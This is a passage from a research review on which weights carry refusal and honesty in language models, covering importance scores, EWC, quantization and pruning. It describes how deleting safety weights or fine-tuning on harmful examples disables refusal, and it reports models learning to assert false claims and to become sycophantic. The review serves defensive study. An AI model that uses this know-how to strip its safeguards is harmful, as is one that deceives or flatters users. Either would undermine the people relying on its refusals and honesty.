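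The gap could be smaller under a graded penalty such as EWC. A weight just outside the top 5% still has a substantial task score, so the penalty would partly restrain it, while freezing only the top 5% would leave it free to change. The Fisher values in EWC can also rank weights differently from SNIP. Wei and colleagues' task data contained nothing related to safety, so scores from an instruction dataset that includes refusals might cover more of these weights.

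None of this shows that freezing the missing weights during fine-tuning would preserve refusal. Wei and colleagues tested that separately.

### Whether there is one set of refusal weights

Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the subtraction on Llama-2-7B-chat with Wanda scores and saw the same pattern, with most of the effect in the MLPs. The result therefore depends less on SNIP, but both studies used the same model and the same source of harmful requests.

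Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, worked with newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They mainly studied the weights that help a model write a harmful answer once it has failed to refuse, but they also needed to switch refusal off. They did this separately with the 2024 method and with one that computes the loss on harmful answers instead of refusals and keeps the sign of each score, which singles out weights that make such answers less likely. The two deletions had similar effects on behavior, but the 2024 method deleted about 2,600 times as many weights. Most of the weights it selected must therefore be unnecessary for removing refusal, and the 3% figure reflects the selection method more than how much of the network refusal occupies.

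Orgad and colleagues also report that the two sets overlap by only 0.02%, but this may not mean that refusal depends on two unrelated groups of weights. Elsewhere in the paper they measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which cannot exceed 0.04% when one set is 2,600 times larger than the other, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. If they used the index here too, about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

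Their results on harmful answers suggest that training affects how separate a behavior's weights are from those of other skills. In models with safety training, they could delete the weights behind harmful answers with little harm to other skills. In the corresponding models without it, the same reduction in harmful answers did more damage. The separation grew over the training stages of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, especially once training began to use comparisons between better and worse responses. The same method did not separate factual knowledge from other skills. If refusal follows the same course as harmful answers, more safety training could reduce the overlap between its weights and those that ordinary tasks use, and a task-based score would then miss more of the refusal weights. Nobody appears to have measured this directly for refusal.

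The most serious challenge comes from Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They reasoned that if a model has a definite set of safety weights, different collections of harmful requests should identify the same set. They ran the scoring on ten safety datasets for each of four models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. For each model, they divided the number of weights identified by all ten datasets by the number identified by at least one, so identical sets would give 1.

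| Score | All top safety weights | After removing top task weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that the methods do not find a stable region independent of the dataset. But the measure is strict, because a weight missing from a single list counts as a disagreement. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the top 1% of weights by SNIP gave a value of 0.29, so at least 29% of each list appeared on all ten. Unrelated lists of that size would share almost no weights. The result is better described as a stable core plus many weights that change with the dataset.

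The second column matters more for the comparison with task weights. When the researchers removed the top 2% of task weights from those lists, the value fell from 0.29 to 0.18. This drop means that the core, the weights that appear in every list, lost a larger share of its members than the lists as a whole did. The safety weights that are found every time are therefore disproportionately ones that tasks also use. The safety-only weights, which a task-based score leaves unprotected, are harder to identify consistently.

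Part of the variation reflects what the requests are about. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, datasets with more similar content gave more similar lists, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. Some of the rest may be noise from using only 128 examples. Li, Su and colleagues used a single task dataset, so they have no comparable figure for the stability of a list of task weights. They also measured only which weights the lists contained, and two quite different lists could still have the same effect on refusal, as the two deletions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did.

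The formatting of the examples also affects the scores. Orgad and colleagues got much better results when they left out the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. They suspect that scoring with the markup included picks up weights that process the markup itself.

### Deleting a weight and shifting it

The deletion experiments are limited because fine-tuning shifts weights instead of deleting them, and testing more models and datasets would not fix this. A small shift changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the size of the shift, and that size depends on the new data.

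A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has a SNIP score of 0.01, and a weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 1 has a score of 0.001, so the first looks ten times as important. But if fine-tuning moves the first by 0.001 and the second by 0.01, the estimated effects on the loss are 0.00002 and 0.01, so the second weight matters 500 times as much.

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*. They first fine-tuned each model on a small set of harmful examples, which broke its refusals. Then they copied only some of the changed weights into the original model and measured how much of the damage this reproduced. They chose the weights by SNIP score, by the size of the shift, or by the shift multiplied by the gradient. The last method needed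 the fewest weights. Its top 20% reproduced nearly all of the damage, while the top 20% by SNIP score reproduced less.

The weights whose deletion disables refusal are therefore an imperfect guide to the weights through which fine-tuning undoes it. The comparison was not quite even, because the shift-based score uses the fine-tuned model, which a developer does not have when deciding what to protect. The fine-tuning data was also entirely harmful. Word problems or other benign data would produce different shifts, and Wei and colleagues' deletions don't show whether those shifts would reach the unprotected refusal weights or how large they would be.

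### Evidence from compressed models

Engineers also use importance scores to make models smaller, which offers another test of scores computed from ordinary text. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the closest value the format allows, which changes nearly every weight slightly. AWQ and GPTQ, two common methods that use four bits per weight, run the model on sample text to estimate which rounding errors would disturb its layers most, and keep those errors small. If the sample poorly identifies the weights behind refusal, quantization should damage refusal more than general quality. Quantization resembles fine-tuning more than deletion does because it shifts weights by small amounts, though rounding doesn't tend to push them toward any new behavior.

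The sample affects which skills survive. *UniComp* (2026) replaced the usual text with math and science problems when compressing Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Pruned models became much better at reasoning. Quantized models reasoned about as well as before but lost knowledge. In one case, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 79.6% to 54.6%.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured refusal and general quality on six models with at most about 7 billion weights each. Of the eleven versions compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, seven refused far fewer harmful requests than the original, while their quality scores improved or fell by no more than two points. An engineer who checked only quality scores would have approved all seven. The refusal rate fell by 12 to 16 points in Mistral-7B and by 62 to 68 points in the smallest Llama model. The quality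 score compares the content of an answer with a reference text, so it could easily miss a loss of skill that an exam would reveal.

In the same study, neurons that responded very differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. This would be expected if the sample text undervalued them, but the extra error was no larger in the models that lost their refusals than in the others, so it cannot fully explain the loss. The study also tested Q4_K_M, another format with roughly four bits per weight, which normally needs no sample text. It changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, compared with up to 57 for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. This is only a hint that the sample text is the cause, because the formats differ in other ways too, including slightly more bits per weight in Q4_K_M.

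*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found much less damage after applying AWQ and GPTQ to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On one set of harmful English requests, the ASR changed by between −0.7 and +2.3 points. On another set, the share of safe responses fell by at most 5 points in English, but by up to 8 in Korean and 17 in Arabic. The larger drops in Korean and Arabic may be partly because the text that these methods normally sample is mostly English.

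Model size probably explains much of the disagreement. Kadadekar's largest losses were in models with fewer than 3 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies tested, was not among the seven failures. Refusal can therefore survive compression guided by ordinary text, at least in English and in somewhat larger models. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that after quantization, instruction following, refusal, and resistance to prompts that invite deception deteriorated independently of one another.

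Pruning has generally done more harm to refusal. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing whole layers from small models reduced the share of unsafe requests they refused from 66–97% to 29–51%. Further training then repaired the pruned models to some extent. When the training data included safety examples, a Qwen model returned to its original behavior, refusing 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones. Without those examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

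The choice of what to prune also affects refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compared a standard method with one that tries to preserve the parts of the network involved in refusal. With 30% of Llama-2-7B-chat pruned, the model failed to refuse 35% of the time under the standard method and 22% under the safety-aware one.

Al Hakim and colleagues tried a similar correction for quantization, using scores similar to EWC's. They averaged the squared gradient over safety examples, subtracted the same quantity for general instructions, and added a matching score for social bias. They kept the top 60% of weights by this total at full precision and compressed the rest with AWQ. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe responses rose from 81% under plain AWQ to 90% in English, and from 25% to 89% in Arabic.

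The Arabic figure is hard to interpret because the uncompressed model gave safe responses only 32% of the time. Protecting weights can at best preserve what a model already does, so something else must have changed its behavior. Keeping 60% of the weights at full precision would also reduce the rounding error regardless of which weights were kept. A stricter comparison kept only 20%, chosen by either the squared-gradient scores or SNIP. On one set of harmful requests, the ASR was 6.7% with the squared-gradient scores and 9.3% with SNIP. On a second set, SNIP did better, with 3.4% against 4.8%.

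## Why well-learned refusals can receive low importance scores

If scores from ordinary tasks miss about half of the top refusal weights, computing the scores from refusals would correct the data but not the estimator. The usual estimator squares the gradient of the loss, which is small for any answer the model already gives with near certainty. A model with thorough safety training refuses straightforward harmful requests almost every time, so its refusals may well be among the examples with the smallest gradients.

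### The gradient of a confident answer

The last layer of a language model produces one number for each token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, written zₖ for token k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the recorded token is c, the loss is −log p_c, which equals −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of the second term with respect to zₖ is pₖ. The first term contributes −1 for the recorded token and nothing for the others. With yₖ equal to 1 for the recorded token and 0 for the rest, this gives

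∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

A last-layer weight that connects an input h to logit k has the gradient (pₖ − yₖ)h. Liu and Chang base their analysis of EWC on this expression. The weight's importance score is the average of the squared gradient, (pₖ − yₖ)²h². When the model is nearly certain of the recorded token c, p_c − 1 is close to zero, and so is every other pₖ. All the last-layer scores then shrink, including those of the weights that make the model certain. The gradients of earlier layers are built from the same differences, so they shrink too.

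Suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", the recorded word is "Sorry", and the model gives it probability p. The empirical Fisher value for its logit is (1 − p)². The exact Fisher averages over both words, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

| Probability of "Sorry" | Empirical Fisher | Exact Fisher | Exact ÷ empirical |
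|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 999 |

As safety training raises the probability of refusing from 0.6 to 0.99, the empirical Fisher value falls by a factor of 1,600 and the exact value by a factor of 24. Computing the Fisher exactly therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Liu and Chang present vanishing gradients as a new finding about EWC, but Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) had already described the underlying effect in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. They pointed out that large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which brings the individual gradients and the empirical Fisher close to zero even where the loss is still curved. They also argue that the empirical Fisher approaches the exact one only when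 the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers and there is enough data for the model's size. Defenders of the empirical Fisher commonly claim that a good fit is enough.

The defense is especially weak for refusals. If 1% of the recorded replies began with "Sure", the empirical average at p = 0.99 would be 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099, which matches the exact value. But a safety dataset, such as the one Wei and colleagues built, normally contains only refusals, so the average omits the term for compliant replies, which makes up 99% of the exact value.

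As an alternative, Kunstner and colleagues recommend drawing one answer per example from the model and using that answer's gradient. This takes no more compute than the empirical Fisher and is correct on average, but it would be noisy for confident refusals. With 128 requests and p = 0.99, there is a 28% chance that no draw is "Sure", which leaves the estimate at 0.0001. At p = 0.999, the chance is 88%.

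### How much the estimator changes forgetting

Van de Ven ran the five-task CIFAR-10 experiment with five ways of computing the Fisher values, using the best λ for each.

| Method | Answers used for each example | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All classes, weighted by probability | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | All classes, weighted by probability | 84.6% | 668 s |
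| Sampled | One class drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | The recorded class | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batched | The recorded class, with gradients added over 128 examples before squaring | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | None | 69.5% | 627 s |

The empirical Fisher achieved 89% of the exact Fisher's improvement. The batched version did about as well, even though adding gradients before squaring lets those with opposite signs cancel. On the easier handwritten digits, all five methods finished between 98.9% and 99.1%, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one.

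These results suggest that shrinking all the scores by a similar factor does little harm, because a larger λ makes up for it. Without that adjustment, the penalty can be too small to have any effect. When Lim and See (2026), in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, computed the scores after training had converged, the EWC penalty was only about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss. They fixed this by computing the scores at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still sizable. Someone who fine-tunes a released chat model usually has no such intermediate version.

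Van de Ven advises computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples instead of approximating it on all of them. This is practical with two classes per task, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position, and an exact calculation would need a separate gradient for each token.

Crude importance scores still contain useful information. Li and colleagues replaced the Fisher values in EWC with the running average of squared gradients that the optimizer already keeps. Both the original and modified versions worked significantly better than penalizing changes to every weight equally.

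No value of λ can correct scores that are too small for some examples and not for others. In the two-word example, if half of a scoring set consists of refusals at p = 0.99 and the other half of ordinary answers at p = 0.6, the refusals contribute less than 0.1% of the total empirical Fisher value, compared with 4% of the exact Fisher value. Raising λ enough to protect the refusals would nearly freeze the weights that the ordinary answers depend on.

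Wiest measured this imbalance in a small network that sorted points into two classes. When 5% of the training labels were wrong, the mislabeled points accounted for 78% of the total importance, because the network predicted them badly and their gradients were large. When he divided each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output, plus a small constant, the mislabeled points' share fell to 5.4%. A refusal dataset could have a similar problem if it includes some borderline requests that the model would normally answer. Those few examples would largely determine the scores, and the clear refusals that the developer most wants to keep would have little influence.

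Correcting the imbalance helped modestly in Wiest's main test, which trained an image classifier on ten tasks in turn. Final accuracy was 28.1% without protection, 64.2% with the empirical Fisher, 64.8% with one sampled answer per example, and 66.2% with the correction. On three language tasks, the same methods finished between 56.9% and 57.6%, and training without any penalty reached 57.0%. The language results therefore provide little evidence about which estimator is best, since EWC hardly helped with any estimator.

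### Logits reversal

Liu and Chang's repair reverses the sign of every logit when computing the importance scores. The reversed probabilities are

p̃ₖ = exp(−zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ)

and the gradient becomes yₖ − p̃ₖ. A token the model is sure of gets a reversed probability near zero, so its gradient is near 1. In the two-word example the score is p², which is 0.36 at p = 0.6 and 0.98 at p = 0.99, so it rises with confidence. This is also the score that the ordinary formula would give if the recorded word were "Sure". Logits reversal therefore resembles the method of Orgad and colleagues that scored weights by the loss on harmful answers.

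Liu and Chang tested it in 18 settings across three image datasets, and its final accuracy was higher than EWC's in all of them. With CIFAR-100 split into equal tasks, accuracy rose from 17.8% to 46.9% for five tasks and from 5.5% to 18.0% for twenty.

They also added up the last-layer scores for each class, using images from a single class. The correct class received 0.219 with EWC and 41.38 with logits reversal, 189 times as much. But its share of the total over the five listed classes only rose from 56% to 62%. For these images, logits reversal mostly made the scores larger, which a larger λ would also have done.

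Wiest's results support this explanation, at least for some tasks. He chose λ separately for each method, and the best value for EWC on his ten-task image benchmark was about 100 times the best value for logits reversal. With these settings, EWC did slightly better, at 59.8% against 56.9%. But tuning λ was not enough on a task that requires labeling every pixel of a photograph, where EWC scored 9.5%, barely above the 9.2% without protection, while logits reversal scored 30.8%.

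Liu and Chang's comparison is also limited because it omits the exact Fisher. They used PyCIL, a software library whose version of EWC, according to van de Ven, sums gradients over a batch before squaring them. Liu and Chang's published code for logits reversal does the same.

Liu and Chang make the opposite criticism of Memory Aware Synapses, which scores weights by their effect on the length of the output vector. The derivative of that length with respect to a logit zₖ is zₖ divided by the length, so a large negative logit counts as much as a positive one of the same size. Suppose three tokens have logits of 10, 0 and −10. The first has a probability of 0.99995 and the third about two in a billion, but both get the same importance. Liu and Chang call this "redundant protection" because a small change in the third logit would have practically no effect on the answer, and protecting its weights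 leaves less freedom to learn new tasks.

Despite this flaw, Memory Aware Synapses beat EWC in 17 of their 18 settings. In Wiest's main image test, however, it did much worse than EWC (46.0% against 64.2%). The ranking of these methods evidently depends a lot on the model and the settings.

The three-token example also shows a weakness in logits reversal. The third token's reversed probability is almost 1, so it scores as high as the correct token. When the correct answer's reversed probability is near zero, those of the wrong answers must add up to nearly 1, so they can all be small, as Liu and Chang argue they are, only if they are spread over many answers. For refusal, protecting some rejected tokens would be useful, since the weights that keep "Sure" improbable are part of what the developer wants to preserve. But neither method distinguishes "Sure" from tokens that would never begin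 a reply.

The expression p − y holds for any softmax output, including a chat model's next-token probabilities. The evidence that small gradients weaken EWC comes mainly from image networks, and Liu and Chang, van de Ven, and Wiest did not test refusal. The claim that confident refusals get low scores in a chat model is an inference from the formula, and nobody has shown that logits reversal would protect those refusals.

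### Long refusals and their first words

A refusal often continues for several sentences after the words that decide it. Averaging importance over the whole reply can therefore give higher scores to weights that affect the explanation than to weights that affect the decision. Suppose a reply has 50 tokens. Weight A has a gradient of 0.4 on the first token and zero on the rest, and weight B has a gradient of zero on the first token and 0.1 on each of the other 49. The squared gradients add up to 0.16 for A and 0.49 for B, so B ranks higher even though only A affects the decision to refuse. If the program adds the gradients before squaring and B's all have the same sign, B's total rises to about 24 while A's stays at 0.16.

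Differences in token probability could make this worse. A model may assign a probability near 1 to starting its response with "I", but a much lower probability to either "illegal" or "unlawful" in the fourth sentence. With the empirical Fisher, one later token at p = 0.6 contributes as much squared gradient at the output as 1,600 opening tokens at p = 0.99 combined, so the score would mostly reflect the choice of wording.

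Wei and colleagues used two versions of the safety data, one with whole replies and one with only the opening judgment, which allows a rough test of this. The shorter version averaged about 49 tokens per example, down from 176. When they subtracted the top task weights and deleted the remaining safety weights, the two versions gave very similar results. The short version made a larger difference only when they deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores and then attacked the model with optimized strings or by manipulating its token choices.

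Dilution therefore did not prevent this method from finding weights that refusal depends on. The subtraction may be part of the reason, because the weights used to write a polite explanation are also used to write ordinary answers, so it would tend to remove them. EWC has no such step, so dilution could affect it more. SNIP also uses the size of the gradient without squaring it. In the two-word example, raising p from 0.6 to 0.99 reduces that size by a factor of 40 and the empirical Fisher by a factor of 1,600.

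Wei and colleagues' success also shows that small gradients can still identify the right weights, because they ranked weights within each row, and multiplying every score by the same factor does not change the ranking. Squared gradients can still show a strong pattern too. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) found a few dominant directions in Fisher matrices computed from safe completions.

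### When a low score is correct

A low Fisher value can be accurate. It estimates the effect of a very small parameter change, which does little to a confident refusal. In the two-word example, the gap between the logits must shrink by 0.41 to make "Sure" as likely as "Sorry" if the model starts at p = 0.6, but by 4.6 if it starts at p = 0.99. The more confident refusal can withstand about eleven times as much change in the gap, so it needs less protection against small disturbances.

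For larger changes, the estimate is much too low. The table starts from p = 0.99 and compares the damage predicted by the exact Fisher value with the actual Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old probabilities.

| Reduction in the logit gap | New probability of "Sorry" | Predicted damage | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 9.2 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 4.50 |

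When the model refuses only half the time, the exact Fisher underestimates the damage by a factor of six, and the empirical Fisher by a factor of about 600. This happens because the loss is nearly flat around a confident answer and gets steeper as confidence falls, while the quadratic penalty uses the same curvature throughout. A low score is therefore a reasonable guide if fine-tuning barely changes the logits on harmful requests, but a poor one if fine-tuning changes them enough to turn a refusal into compliance, which is what the protection is meant to prevent.

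## How fine-tuning damages honesty and which weights restore it

Ordinary fine-tuning can also stop a model from admitting ignorance. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions and answers about invented contracts. They then asked it 187 questions about other made-up things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. The original model would say that it did not know, but after training, none of its replies properly admitted ignorance.

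Training that rewards correct answers can have a similar effect. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that fine-tuning models to reason improved their accuracy but made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) attributes this kind of loss to rewards that do not discourage overconfident answers.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Fisher scores to find weights that could restore the honesty lost in fine-tuning. Their method relies on a claim about what fine-tuning damages.

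### Knowing and saying

To admit ignorance when it should, a model must be able to distinguish questions it can answer from those it cannot, and to reflect that difference in its replies. Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages only the second ability. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They then tested it on FalseQA, which mixes sensible questions with ones that rest on a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers.

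They first observed that the damaged model's honesty recovered substantially after about 60 gradient steps of training on examples that admit ignorance, which seems too few to rebuild a lost ability. But a model could also learn in 60 steps to say "I don't know" more often to every question. In their main comparison, the same kind of training left the model slightly worse than before at telling the two kinds of FalseQA question apart.

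The second observation is stronger. Shi and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the original model's internal activations. The probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model without retraining, so the pattern they relied on had survived fine-tuning.

That pattern may reflect the wording of the questions more than any internal representation of what the model doesn't know. In a related experiment, Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained pairs of models on correct and incorrect answers. Probes distinguished the paired models' activations almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions.

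Shen and colleagues also report evidence against Shi and colleagues' claim. In their plot of final-layer activations along a few main directions of variation, familiar facts and fictional material formed separate groups in the original model but overlapped after fine-tuning on the contracts. The two results are compatible because a probe uses every direction and can detect a difference that doesn't show in a plot of only a few. The training data also differed, since the contracts, unlike HotpotQA, taught the model to answer questions about fictional companies.

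Results from a very different task support the distinction between knowing and saying. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded a small model for asserting, without proof, that a conclusion followed from given rules. The model learned to make this claim even when it was false. On the simpler version of the task, a probe fitted before training could still read the correct answer from the model's activations.

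### How the repair works

Shi and colleagues' method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, along with 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples. It scores neurons, each a slice of a weight matrix, instead of individual weights.

Each neuron's score is the average squared gradient for the recorded answers, as in the empirical Fisher. The justification resembles the derivation of EWC but also assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights randomly and by similar amounts in every direction. The expected damage to honesty from changing a neuron is then proportional to its Fisher value. Real fine-tuning moves weights systematically, so the score is only a rough guide to the damage.

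Each neuron gets one score from the honesty data and one from the task data, which combine into a priority:

r = s_hon · log(s_hon / s_task)

A neuron with an honesty score of 0.04 and a task score of 0.01 has a priority of 0.055. If its task score were 0.08, its priority would be −0.028. A neuron with an honesty score of 0.001 and a task score of 0.00001 has a priority of only 0.005, despite its much larger ratio of honesty to task score, because it matters little to honesty. The set-difference method for refusal excludes every weight whose task score is above a cutoff, while this formula compares each neuron's two scores.

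The overall size of the scores can change the ranking, because doubling every task score would subtract s_hon · log 2 from each priority. Confident answers get small empirical Fisher values, so the choice of neurons depends partly on how confidently the model predicts each dataset.

The method takes the top half of the neurons in each matrix as candidates, then measures how far fine-tuning moved them:

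d = ‖(W − W′) ⊙ M‖ / ‖W ⊙ M‖

W and W′ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and M is 1 for candidates and 0 elsewhere, so d is the size of the change relative to the original weights. The method restores the candidates in the 40% of layers with the largest d to their original values. This affects 20% of the parameters.

The restored neurons sit in a network whose other weights have changed. Suppose a layer adds two inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 1, and fine-tuning moved the second weight to 1.2. If both inputs are 1 on honesty examples, the sum is 2.2 instead of the original 2, even with the first weight restored to 1. Lowering the first weight to 0.8 brings the sum back to 2 without altering the weight that fine-tuning changed for the task.

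The compensation step makes this kind of adjustment throughout the restored neurons to minimize ‖W_hc X − W_orig X‖², where X is the layer's inputs on the honesty examples, W_orig is the original weights and W_hc is the repaired weights. A formula based on the curvature of this quantity gives the adjustment directly, so the repair needs no further training and takes about four minutes on one GPU.

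### What the repair restored

Shi and colleagues report two measures of honesty. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The table shows both measures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on HotpotQA, before and after the repair.

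| Test | F1 | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent concepts | 35.46 → 71.90 | 13.78 → 35.80 |
| Known and unknown questions | 68.50 → 82.90 | 50.06 → 62.00 |
| Natural questions designed to induce refusal | 32.43 → 71.70 | 17.10 → 38.00 |
| SelfAware | 67.01 → 69.40 | 51.14 → 59.80 |
| FalseQA | 56.51 → 68.30 | 23.34 → 17.60 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed, from 30.65% to 30.30%. The refusal gap grew on four of the five tests, but on FalseQA it shrank while F1 rose.

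This can happen because a model can raise its F1 by refusing often. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that declines everything has an F1 of 66.7 and a gap of zero. As one alternative, Shi and colleagues mixed admissions of ignorance into the HotpotQA training, and the resulting model came close to this on FalseQA, with an F1 of 67.05 and a gap of 2.28.

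If FalseQA is balanced, as that result suggests, the refusal rates can be calculated from the two measures. Before the repair, the model declined about 50% of the false-premise questions and 26% of the sensible ones. Afterwards it declined about 89% and 71%. For nonexistent concepts, the same calculation shows refusals rising from 24% to 82% on the unanswerable questions and from 10% to 46% on the answerable ones. The repaired model therefore declines many more questions, many of them answerable. The main results omit the original model, so it is unclear how much of this caution was there before fine-tuning.

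Other ways of teaching models to abstain also make them decline answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to decline questions that its documents could not answer. The training raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

Shi and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. These figures are averages over the five honesty tests, again after HotpotQA training.

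| Version | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.65 |
| Random neurons, no compensation | 54.2 | 23.0 | 29.70 |
| Chosen neurons, no compensation | 66.0 | 33.1 | 30.37 |
| Random neurons, compensation | 65.4 | 36.3 | 29.60 |
| Neurons chosen by honesty score alone, compensation | 70.4 | 33.2 | 28.30 |
| Full method | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.30 |

Choosing the right neurons helps, since the full method produces a refusal gap 6.3 points larger with the chosen neurons than with random ones. But restoring the chosen neurons without compensation widened the gap by only two points, so much of the improvement came from compensation, which fits the layers' outputs to the original model's on honesty examples. After training on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, restoration alone widened the gap by more, about seven points.

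Ignoring the task scores lowered HotpotQA accuracy by two points, so some neurons that matter to honesty also matter to the task. Including those scores directed the repair to neurons that mattered less to the task, and honesty still improved. Some weights that are useful for honesty therefore have relatively low task scores, and a penalty computed from HotpotQA would only weakly restrict changes to them. The method repairs honesty after the damage and requires honesty examples. Shi and colleagues did not test whether holding the same neurons fixed during fine-tuning would have prevented the loss of honesty.

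### Protecting honesty during training

Shen and colleagues tested protection during training. They ran EWC with Fisher values computed from questions the original model could not answer, so the values reflected the behavior they wanted to keep. EWC barely helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which after training on the contracts properly admitted ignorance on 1.6% of the made-up questions, compared with zero without protection. Replaying examples of unanswerable questions during training kept the rate at 80.6%. EWC did little better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 7.9%.

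The scoring data cannot be the whole explanation, because freezing weights by similar scores worked far better than EWC. When Shen and colleagues froze the 80% of weights with the highest Fisher values for abstention, the Llama model admitted ignorance 90.5% of the time. The EWC penalty may have been too weak. They give no value for λ when they describe it, but the model learned the contracts perfectly despite the penalty. The original model may also have admitted ignorance so confidently that the Fisher values were small.

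Freezing a random 80% of the weights achieved 80.6%, so most of the benefit came from restricting how much of the model could change. The extra ten points from importance scores may also be overstated, because Shen and colleagues computed the scores on the test questions.

Even then, freezing did not reliably preserve honesty on questions close to the training data. When asked for the delivery address in a contract it had never seen, a model trained with most of its weights frozen invented a street in Brussels. Shen and colleagues' full method adds a term that keeps the model's answers unchanged when random names replace those in the training questions. With this term, the model admitted that it didn't know the delivery address, as the original model had, and the overall rate rose to about 95% whether they froze weights at random or by importance.

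### Weights tied to sycophancy and lying

A model that readily admits ignorance may still deceive, either by asserting something it represents internally as false or by abandoning a correct answer to agree with the user (sycophancy). Several recent studies have looked for the parts of a model that produce these behaviors.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) adapted the signed scores that Orgad and colleagues had used for harmful answers. Setting 1,000 weights to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B made the models less likely to adopt a user's false claim, with little effect on other skills. But it also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers instead selected weights for accepting reliable corrections, about a third of the 1,000 were the same.

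*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a link between honesty and refusal. It identified neurons, usually fewer than one in a thousand, whose activity predicted false answers to trivia questions. Amplifying these neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give in to mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. Protecting a model's resistance to one of these failures might therefore help preserve its resistance to the others.

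It is less certain exactly which neurons matter. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that such neurons predict false answers, but switching them off changed accuracy by no more than 2.4 points. In Gemma 3 4B, the activity of 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated closely with that of neurons outside the selection. Freezing only the selected neurons could therefore leave others with a similar role free to change.

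Narrow interventions can also reduce sycophancy on some subjects while increasing it on others. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B to reduce sycophancy. The share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports a more uniform result from ten neurons in Qwen3-4B. Doubling their activity raised the share of false premises the model corrected from 44% to 72% on 50 new prompts.

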